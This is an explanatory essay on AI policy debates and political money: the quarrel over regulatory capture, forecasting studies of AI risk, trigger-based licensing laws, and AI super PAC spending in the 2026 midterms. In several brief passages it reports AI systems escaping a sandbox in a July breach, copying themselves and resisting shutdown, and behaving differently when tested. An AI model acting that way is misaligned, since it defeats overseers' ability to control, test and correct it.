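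The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six theses of *AI as Normal Technology*, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The project also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. Both sides can find support in the record so far. Chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people within a few years, but reorganizing an institution such as a hospital around a chatbot is much harder than starting to use one.

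Plenty of people and organizations fit none of these camps. Anthropic builds frontier models, warns about them and wants to keep chips from China. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute presented a declaration on keeping AI under human control. It called for criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. The groups that helped draft it included a national teachers' union, an association of Christian leaders and an organization of progressive Democrats, according to Attack of the Fanboy. In July more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now" (Görgen, 2026, in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*).

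### How loyalty gets in the way

Academics who study AI's dangers mostly write with others from their own field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the authors into AI safety, which covers loss of control, and AI ethics, which covers present harms such as bias. About 83 percent of collaborations were between people in the same field, well above the share they found when they shuffled the labels at random. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two fields.

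Those numbers overstate the separation. About half of the authors with two or more papers had done work that used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also counted co-authors, not citations, and people can read their critics without writing papers with them. It would do more harm to a policy debate if researchers cited only their own camp. If five reports take an estimate from the same study, a congressional aide may mistake them for five independent sources.

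Labels make it easier to dismiss someone without finding out what they think. "Doomer" can mean a person who thinks extinction is almost certain, or one who puts the chance at 2 percent and wants companies to report incidents. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has attacked an "AI safety industrial complex", a label that could be used whether or not the safety groups' claims are correct.

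Sacks and AI Now both call warnings of catastrophe fearmongering, but for different reasons. Sacks thinks the warnings help big companies win rules that hurt startups. AI Now thinks they make AI products look powerful, which attracts investment and draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of AI Now's argument in experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments do not show whether talk of catastrophe diverts research money, which is another part of the complaint.

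People who revise a forecast can also expect ridicule. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, three of its authors had median AGI dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031. That fall, they disclosed in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that they had moved those dates to 2030, 2035 and 2033. Krishnan suggested that they rebrand the project. He had a point about the title, since even at publication only one of the three had a median close to 2027. But forecasters ought to change their dates when the evidence changes, and they have less reason to do so publicly if opponents treat each revision as a defeat.

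### The fight over "regulatory capture"

Clark published his speech on October 13, 2025. The next day Sacks, who was still in the White House, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means an industry gets a law or a regulator to serve its interests instead of the public's. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

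The argument quickly turned to who was on whose side. Reid Hoffman, an investor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm had put money into it. Sacks called Hoffman a leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks in one word.

Sacks had accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger and harming startups, both for its own benefit. On the danger, he called Clark's speech fearmongering but did not dispute anything in it. Clark had described the video game boat, the growing use of AI to write code for its own successors, and signs that Anthropic's newest model sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI tool. A critic could reasonably answer that a video game proves little about language models, or that "creature" is a misleading word for a program.

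Amodei answered Sacks's charge about startups a week later. He said that California's law, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's own revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year, 14 times the limit. Amodei slightly overstated the exemption, because smaller developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations still have some duties, such as reporting critical incidents. Very few startups can afford to train such a model, so Sacks's accusation is weak as applied to this law. It would be stronger if applied to dozens of state laws with different thresholds, but Amodei said that he too preferred a single federal standard.

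A law that spares startups can still help Anthropic against its large rivals if Anthropic already does what the law requires. Amodei did not address that possibility. Clark's side also questioned its opponents' motives. In his speech, Clark said that some people were "spending tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool, but he did not say who they were or why they were wrong.

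The quarrel resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might someday be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself. This time the dispute also covered policy. Amodei wrote that whether regulation protects large companies depends on its contents, and said his proposals were meant to slow frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage.

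Kahn, who edits *Fortune*'s AI coverage, sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. However, a restaurant needs a permit to open but doesn't need approval for each new dish, so his comparison supports audits and incident reports better than it supports a license for each model.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a pattern behind many regulations, using the example of American states and towns that banned liquor sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers supported the bans because people who couldn't buy liquor in a shop on Sunday would buy it from them, so they had a financial reason to help those politicians. Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in a 2023 essay. His Baptists were sincere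 believers in AI risk, and his bootleggers were chief executives who wanted rules that would protect them from startups and open-source competitors.

Yandle's idea helps explain why some laws pass and what they contain. It cannot show whether drinking on Sunday is harmful, because bootleggers would profit from a ban on Sunday alcohol sales either way. Similarly, Anthropic could benefit from AI regulation whether or not advanced AI is dangerous.

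A speaker's interest affects how much a warning should count when nobody can check it. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. A company that benefits from regulation would warn her about 90 percent of dangerous models, but also about 60 percent of safe ones. After hearing its warning, she should raise her estimate to about 27 percent. If the warning came from a laboratory that was just as likely to warn her about a dangerous model but raised false alarms about only 10 percent of safe ones, she should raise it to about 69 percent. The company's interest makes its warning weaker evidence of danger, but does not make it evidence that the model is safe.

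Almost everyone in the October exchange had an interest. Sacks had a career in venture capital, Hoffman's firm had invested in Anthropic, and Musk owned a rival. These interests don't prove anyone's claims wrong, since people who contradicted each other had them. Legislators can better apply Yandle's idea by looking for provisions that help a bill's supporters but don't serve its stated purpose. A large license fee for every developer, including those with weak models, would be suspicious, while an exemption for small companies is some evidence against capture.

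### What happened when opponents worked together

For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, roughly human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilization. Nine of the 11 skeptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The 11 concerned participants were all experts in the field. The two groups read, debated online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", events by about 2030 that would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table gives each group's median answers from *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

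| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI exceeds human performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

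The gap between the skeptics and the concerned group shrank by about five points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates, and many participants said that the arguments had not caused their change. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so the disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. Both expected very capable AI this century, but they differed about how quickly it would become dominant, how often it would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

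The best crux they found was whether independent evaluators would find, by 2030, that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Resolving it would close only about 5 percent of the gap. Skeptics said they would take a real demonstration more seriously than a long theoretical argument. The July 2026 breach comes closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, although escaping a sandbox does not necessarily show that an agent can keep itself running. Another strong crux was whether the participants' peers would change their minds, which suggests that group loyalty, or at least trust in one's group, affected even these estimates.

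The study had only 22 participants, and a different group might have moved more. Open Philanthropy paid for it. The funder's staff and other members of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, recommended the concerned experts. Researchers in other fields who have collaborated with their opponents also report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent described a change of belief, 24 percent described none and 41 percent said it was complicated.

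Some of the gap may come from asking for a single number for AI risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, illustrates the problem with a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The probability of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Similarly, a skeptic who counts only established dangers and a worried expert who includes possible ones could give very different numbers for the same evidence. Reporting both the lower and upper figures would make this source of disagreement visible.

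Even the skeptics' estimate is large enough to matter for policy. If an existential catastrophe killed all eight billion people now alive, a 0.12 percent chance of one would mean an expected loss of 9.6 million lives. Many of the skeptics considered their own numbers worryingly high.

Larger groups have since shifted their views somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public in a project called LEAP. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked them to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by about half. The public's ratings barely changed, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their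 AI Timelines* (2026).

People can expect AI to be important without expecting it to be dangerous, and most of the experts predicted that its overall effect on the United States would be good. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly through 2030 and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. The median expert put the chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, at 62 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 70 percent, even though superforecasters made up most of the skeptics in 2023.

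Legislators cannot yet use past accuracy to decide which camp to trust. In a 2022 tournament of 169 forecasters, both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI test results, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, and that forecasters' accuracy had no clear relation to their views on extinction.

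The most useful agreement was between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. At a workshop in July 2025, several writers from the two sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted their joint statement in Asterisk. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade.

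Neither side gave up its long-term view. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, while the *AI 2027* team thought strong AGI would probably come within ten years. The two sides also made a joint prediction that proved wrong. They expected that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by the fall of 2026 AI systems were finding important new results in mathematics without human help.

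The two sides agreed on much of policy. Both said that developers had not solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, and that current systems should not control critical infrastructure. They wanted frontier companies to disclose their safety measures, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers. They also wanted governments to hire enough technical staff to follow the industry, and to watch for companies secretly using AI to make rapid advances in AI.

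### Laws that do not depend on one camp being right

Incident reporting is the easiest measure to defend under several views of AI. If AI is close to escaping control, reports could provide a warning. If AI spreads as electricity did, reports would show which products fail and where. Even superforecasters who doubt that AI will cause extinction expect incidents worth reporting. The definition of an incident matters, because a law that counts only disasters with more than 50 victims would miss the wrongful arrests and denied benefits that concern AI Now. People in Sacks's camp may also object to any new agency created to collect the reports.

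Legislators can also pass a strict rule that takes effect only when evaluators measure a particular ability. Congress might require approval for new models once a test shows that a model can copy itself to outside computers and resist shutdown. Suppose that approval would cost the industry $10 billion a year and the tests $1 billion. A skeptic who sees a 5 percent chance that the ability will appear next year expects this law to cost $1.5 billion, far less than the $10 billion cost of requiring approval immediately. Someone who sees an 80 percent chance expects it to cost $9 billion, and gets the approval rule if the ability appears. They can vote for the same bill without agreeing on the odds.

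The main objection is that the trigger may come too late. An AI can do damage before anyone has finished testing it, as the July breach showed, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Testing models during training and setting the trigger at an early warning sign would help but produce more false alarms. Tests also become obsolete. Amodei had "mixed feelings" about a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, because he thought its precise tests were too rigid for a fast-moving field, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Congress could name the dangerous ability in the law and let an agency update the test, but that would give the agency the kind of discretion Sacks distrusts.

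A review date requires officials to report on how a law is working, while an expiry date ends the law unless Congress renews it. Opponents of regulation have reason to doubt that temporary rules stay temporary. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An agency that has hired staff and companies that have paid to comply may prefer to keep a rule that no longer does much good. Supporters of regulation can point instead to the federal ban on assault weapons, which Congress let expire in 2004 after ten years.

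Whether an AI licensing law expires or only comes up for review decides who benefits from a deadlock. Forty-one senators can end a law that expires after five years by blocking a vote on renewal, but if the law has only a review date, they can keep it in force after it is outdated by blocking its repeal. Congress could let the approval requirement expire but make incident reporting permanent, so that the Congress deciding whether to renew the requirement would have several years of reports to consult.

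## What do politicians gain or lose by regulating AI?

A legislator who supports AI regulation may gain votes at the next election, lose them or see no difference. Supporting it can also attract a super PAC with millions of dollars to spend for or against the legislator. In 2026, two networks of AI donors gave candidates their first real experience of such spending.

### Why prevention wins few votes

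Suppose Congress passes a testing law that cuts the chance of a serious AI disaster in the next two years from 4 percent to 2 percent. Developers start paying for tests at once, but there would probably have been no disaster even without the law. A voter who initially thought the law had a 50 percent chance of working should be only about 50.5 percent sure of it after two years without a disaster. Her representative cannot point to anyone the law saved, and much of the benefit may come after he has left office.

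Healy and Malhotra (2009) looked for this problem in federal spending on natural disasters in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They matched the spending with records of disaster damage and county results in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Their statistical model removed national swings and compared each county with itself over time, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican would not distort the result.

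When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. At that rate, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on disaster preparedness produced no detectable gain in votes.

Yet preparedness was a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising preparedness spending by 1 percent, or $6.7 million, reduced disaster damage by 0.105 percent over an election cycle, which they counted as the three fiscal years before an election. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle in the cycles they used, so the reduction was worth $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 within the cycle, and about $15 in total after allowing for interest and for projects wearing out. The $15 is an average, and an additional dollar would have saved less if officials had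 already chosen the most urgent projects. The government nevertheless spent about 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness.

The data give little support to the obvious explanation, that voters are shortsighted. Voters did not reward even the preparedness projects that the government started and finished within one presidential term, nor did they reward relief for shared needs such as clearing debris. Only direct payments to individuals won votes, so people may simply have been rewarding the government for money they received.

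Surveys find much more support for prevention. In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median person gave 48 percent to preparedness, whereas the federal government spent about 30 times as much on relief as on preparedness from 1985 to 2010. Respondents who first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave about $5 million more to preparedness on average. People who had lived through a disaster did not favor preparedness more than others did.

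*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short 2024) found that 69 percent of Americans would put disaster prevention before relief, while 20 percent would put relief first. Majorities of Trump voters and of people who distrust government also chose prevention. Respondents favored an imaginary governor who had spent more on prevention. People don't have to live with the consequences of survey answers, but the paper found that real ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

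Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters don't reward prevention because they rarely hear about it. Journalists cover the rescue after a flood far more than a levee that prevented one. Politicians may add to the problem by underestimating voters' interest. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarizes a 2022 study, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster. If this is right, a politician who publicized a sensible precaution could get some credit for it.

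### How AI differs from hurricanes

The comparison with disaster spending best fits the routine work of AI safety, because few voters will ever know if an evaluator finds a dangerous ability and the developer removes it before release. It fits the costs less well. Taxpayers share the cost of a levee and hardly notice it, while a few companies would bear most of the direct cost of AI regulation and are well aware of it. Researchers could also estimate that a dollar of hurricane preparation saves $15 because hurricanes return every year, but nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for a kind of AI catastrophe that has never happened.

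AI also gets far more publicity than flood control. The July breach of Hugging Face gave legislators a visible warning, and many voters already distrust AI companies. A candidate can therefore win approval by promising to control those companies, before anyone knows whether a law works. The political scientist David Mayhew called this "position taking" in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974). He distinguished it from "credit claiming", in which members of Congress persuade voters that they personally brought about some benefit. Position taking gives a legislator a reason to support AI regulation, but much less reason to care whether the bill is well designed.

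### Why companies organize more easily than the public

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained how a small group can defeat a much larger one that has more at stake in total. Suppose a rule would cost each of ten AI companies $100 million and be worth $10 to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain $3.4 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion. If a $20 million campaign would make the rule 30 percentage points less likely to pass, it would be worth $30 million to each company, so any one of them would profit from paying for the whole campaign.

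To match that campaign, two million citizens would each have to give $10, which is all they stood to gain. Each would also realize that her own $10 made almost no difference and that she would benefit from the rule whether or not she contributed, so most would keep their money. Many voters don't study AI policy for the same reason.

AI fits Olson's argument only partly, because the campaign for regulation also has rich backers. Anthropic and some of its executives have paid for much of that campaign. A donor who cares enough, for whatever reason, can pay for a campaign alone, as the single company does in the example.

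People without such a donor are still at a disadvantage. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers, campaigns for workers' rights as well as AI safety. At the end of June it had nearly $400,000, while the main industry super PAC had $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Two rich sides are better than one, but both sides' money comes largely from people who build AI or invest in it.

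### Two networks of AI money

The industry's main super PAC is Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. It opposes rules that it thinks would hold back innovation or help China overtake the United States, and wants one national standard for AI. Its network received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

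Public First began a few months later to oppose it. Its central nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. OpenAI and Anthropic have stressed that the political groups are independent of them.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
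| Main known donors | The Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic, Dario Amodei, employees of AI companies |
| Policy | One national standard with light regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |

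The spending totals come from NDTV Profit, and Public First supplied its own figure. They include more than direct spending on congressional candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal records for The Intercept, puts the two networks' combined spending in the primaries at $50.7 million. By October 26 they had added only about $8.5 million for the general election. The rest of the totals probably includes state races, issue advertising and overheads. By comparison, Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the midterms.

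Voters have trouble finding out who funds either network. A super PAC must name its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but a nonprofit like Public First Action doesn't have to. When Public First Action gives money to the super PAC Jobs and Democracy, the super PAC's filing lists the nonprofit rather than its donors, so people who give tens of millions of dollars can stay anonymous. Anthropic did identify itself as a donor, and Sledge reports that it barred the nonprofit from spending its gift on elections. But a gift that pays for other work can free up the nonprofit's remaining money for campaigns. Leading the Future has a similar nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors either, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks political money.

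Leading the Future's larger disclosure problem concerns its spending. Its affiliates paid more than $30 million to newly created Delaware companies for services such as consulting and advertising, according to a summary of The Intercept's findings in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC in May that these payments illegally hide which consultants and advertisers did the work. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The FEC has too few members to rule on the complaint.

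Both networks also run ads that never mention AI. In an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, Koltai examined more than 300 online ad campaigns and found that Leading the Future's money paid for one ad praising a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates also used pro-Trump or anti-Trump messages depending on the audience.

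Leading the Future copied this approach from the cryptocurrency industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant in Texas, defended it by saying that the group was trying to help candidates "rather than talking about their own issue all the time". The approach makes sense as campaigning, but a voter who chooses the MAGA warrior has not endorsed a national AI standard or learned anything from the ad that would help her judge one.

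The networks also defend their spending as a whole. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, says it supports politicians who want a national framework that protects consumers "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers". Public First says that it supports strong advocates of AI regulation and that someone has to counter the industry's money. A company can fairly warn that fifty sets of state rules would be costly, and critics of the industry would be foolish to leave it the only big spender. But either side could use the need for a counterweight to justify spending almost any sum, and neither argument justifies leaving AI out of the ads that voters see.

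### The race in New York's 12th district

The networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. He ran for the Manhattan House seat that Jerry Nadler was leaving. The district is so Democratic that the June 23 primary effectively decided the election.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge found a slightly lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million, in federal records. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg 2026) reports $19 million on Bores's side, including spending by other pro-safety super PACs. Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member, had little help from AI donors but received $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

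Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. So Leading the Future helped defeat a prominent supporter of AI regulation, but the winner supports it too.

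The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in that explanation, because it would discourage similar attacks. Bores also had $15 million of support, which could account for much of his rise, and unknown candidates often rise in the polls as voters learn their names. Lasher was the favorite anyway. Measuring the effect of the attack ads would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see them, which is impossible with one election result alone.

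The attack also cost Leading the Future donations. OpenAI employees protested so strongly after the primary that Greg Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation, three times what the group had spent against Bores. In October the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

### Reading the November results

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 won in November, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the totals. Public First backed 17, and ten won. Leading the Future's higher win rate doesn't show that it was more effective, because a group can get a high win rate just by choosing candidates who were going to win anyway.

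Suppose a super PAC backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 50 percent chance. On average, 42 of them will win even if its ads change nobody's mind. If another super PAC backs 17 underdogs who each have a 40 percent chance, about seven should win without its help. Ten wins for the second group would be a better result than 42 for the first, because ten is about three more than expected. These odds are invented, but a fair comparison of the two networks would need real ones, such as those from independent forecasts made before either side spent anything.

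Leading the Future chose many likely winners. NDTV Profit notes that plenty of its candidates had safe seats and little record on AI. In Louisiana and Oklahoma, both safely Republican, it backed Senate candidates who were already front-runners and had Trump's endorsement, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. In a Montana House primary, the group spent $877,000 on ads for Al Olszewski's opponent, and Olszewski lost by 30 points. "I got crushed," he told the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). He could not have matched that spending, but he would probably have lost anyway, because few ad campaigns shift a result by 30 points.

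Its losses came in harder races. It spent $1.4 million on the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr. in an Illinois primary, and he lost. Its biggest bet of the general election was more than $4 million for the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. Even her loss is weak evidence that the money had no effect, because Democrats did unexpectedly well across the country and she might have lost by more without it.

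The Intercept's October analysis found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, though it had reported $34 million in cash. About 31 percent of the $7.4 million went to competitive races, all of it in Graham's race. Public First had spent $1.1 million on the general election.

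Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen thinks the companies had underestimated how much people dislike data centers and AI. A poll for Guardrails Alliance supports his view. About three-quarters of likely voters in three states said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped. However, Guardrails Alliance wants tougher regulation, and most voters never learn who paid for an ad. Early spending also has a simpler explanation. In a safe district, the primary decides who goes to Congress, fewer people vote in it, and outside money has less competition, so a group seeking influence at a low price would spend early even if AI were popular.

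### What the money might buy

The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, is the model for this kind of campaign. It spent $200 million in 2024 on candidates from both parties, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. About $40 million of that went toward defeating Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat and a critic of the industry, and he lost. The next year Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar). The industry wanted the law, and 18 Senate Democrats voted for it.

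Many people in Washington concluded that the crypto industry had scared Congress into supporting the stablecoin bill. But Trump also wanted the bill, Republicans controlled both chambers, and some Democrats thought stablecoins needed rules. In 2026 Fairshake spent another $166 million, and Brown won a Senate seat again. Crypto had also faced less resistance in 2024 than AI did in 2026, because few voters cared about crypto and its critics had no network as large as Public First.

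Campaign money could influence AI policy in at least three ways, and the evidence for each would look different.

Deterrence means that legislators avoid a subject because they have seen what happened to someone else. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PAC spending is "partly about sending a signal to other politicians". The signal can be cheap, since the $8 million spent against Bores would come to $160,000 per legislator if it persuaded 50 others not to sponsor AI bills. A researcher could test for deterrence by checking whether willingness to sponsor such bills fell more after the attack on Bores among legislators who feared a primary challenge than among those who did not.

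So far there is little sign that AI industry money deters legislators from proposing regulation. Trahan, Schiff and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act all put forward strict proposals after the midterms. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his June race for the state Senate. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, argues that members now fear angry voters more than industry money. But deterrence would be hard to detect, because the press rarely reports on bills that legislators decide not to write.

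Access means that a member whom the network helped will listen to its donors. Good experimental evidence shows that donors in general get more access. In a study published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were campaign donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times as likely to take the meeting when their office was told the attendees were donors. A meeting gives donors a chance to supply the facts and arguments a member hears, though it doesn't guarantee the member's vote.

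Both AI networks helped people who were already writing AI law. Leading the Future backed Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, and Public First backed Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor. Public First also spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, survive a primary challenge. These members were interested in AI before the networks backed them, so their later votes are not proof that the money influenced them. A better test would use meeting records and the wording of amendments to compare these members with similar ones who got no help.

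Campaign support does not guarantee agreement, because politicians who feel obliged to listen to an ally may still decide that voters matter more. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat in the anti-MAGA ad, now calls for "federal guardrails".

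Money can also affect which proposals Congress takes up at all, because a friendly committee chair can leave a bill off the schedule. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing popular AI bills sent to chairs the networks supported with those sent to chairs they did not. Political spending can also draw unwanted attention to an issue. Bores told The Intercept that Leading the Future's spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

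Access and influence over the agenda help most when a group wants to stop a law. In the new Senate, opponents can block a bill by keeping 41 of the 44 Republicans together, and Democratic votes can replace any they lose. Hunt said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" and that its supporters should build a broad coalition. A group that lost its most visible races could therefore still get what it wants if it wants no new regulation. A national standard to replace state laws would also need 60 votes.

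### Did AI decide any votes?

Politicians care about an issue's salience, which is how much it matters to people when they decide how to vote. A politician can safely take an unpopular position if nobody votes on it, and can lose an election over a popular one if its opponents care more about the issue than its supporters do. Suppose a district has 300,000 voters, of whom 70 percent want stricter AI rules and 30 percent oppose them. If 1 percent of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who backs the rules gains 2,100 votes. If 3 percent of the opponents would change theirs, perhaps because they work in the industry, the candidate loses 2,700, for a net loss of 600.

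AI was a low priority for voters for most of 2026. Rogelberg reports a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance to voters, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue. In NBC's Election Day exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But a voter who expects AI to be harmful can still choose a candidate because of the cost of living or the war with Iran, so that result doesn't show how much AI mattered to people's votes.

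Reporters disagree about how much AI mattered in November. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) concluded that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thought AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both may be right, because an issue can add to a party's lead without being the reason it won. Democrats won at least 41 more House seats than they needed for a majority, and they won in many kinds of district. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in the Texas governor's race both campaigned against data centers and won, but so many other Democrats won that these victories prove little about the issue's effect. A better test would be whether Democrats who made data centers a major theme did better than similar Democrats who did not.

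Voters passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centers. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of the measures were in Ohio and that the measures ranged from bans to zoning rules. Cato favors light regulation, but both points are fair. The measures are still the clearest case of AI deciding how people voted, because that part of the ballot was only about data centers.

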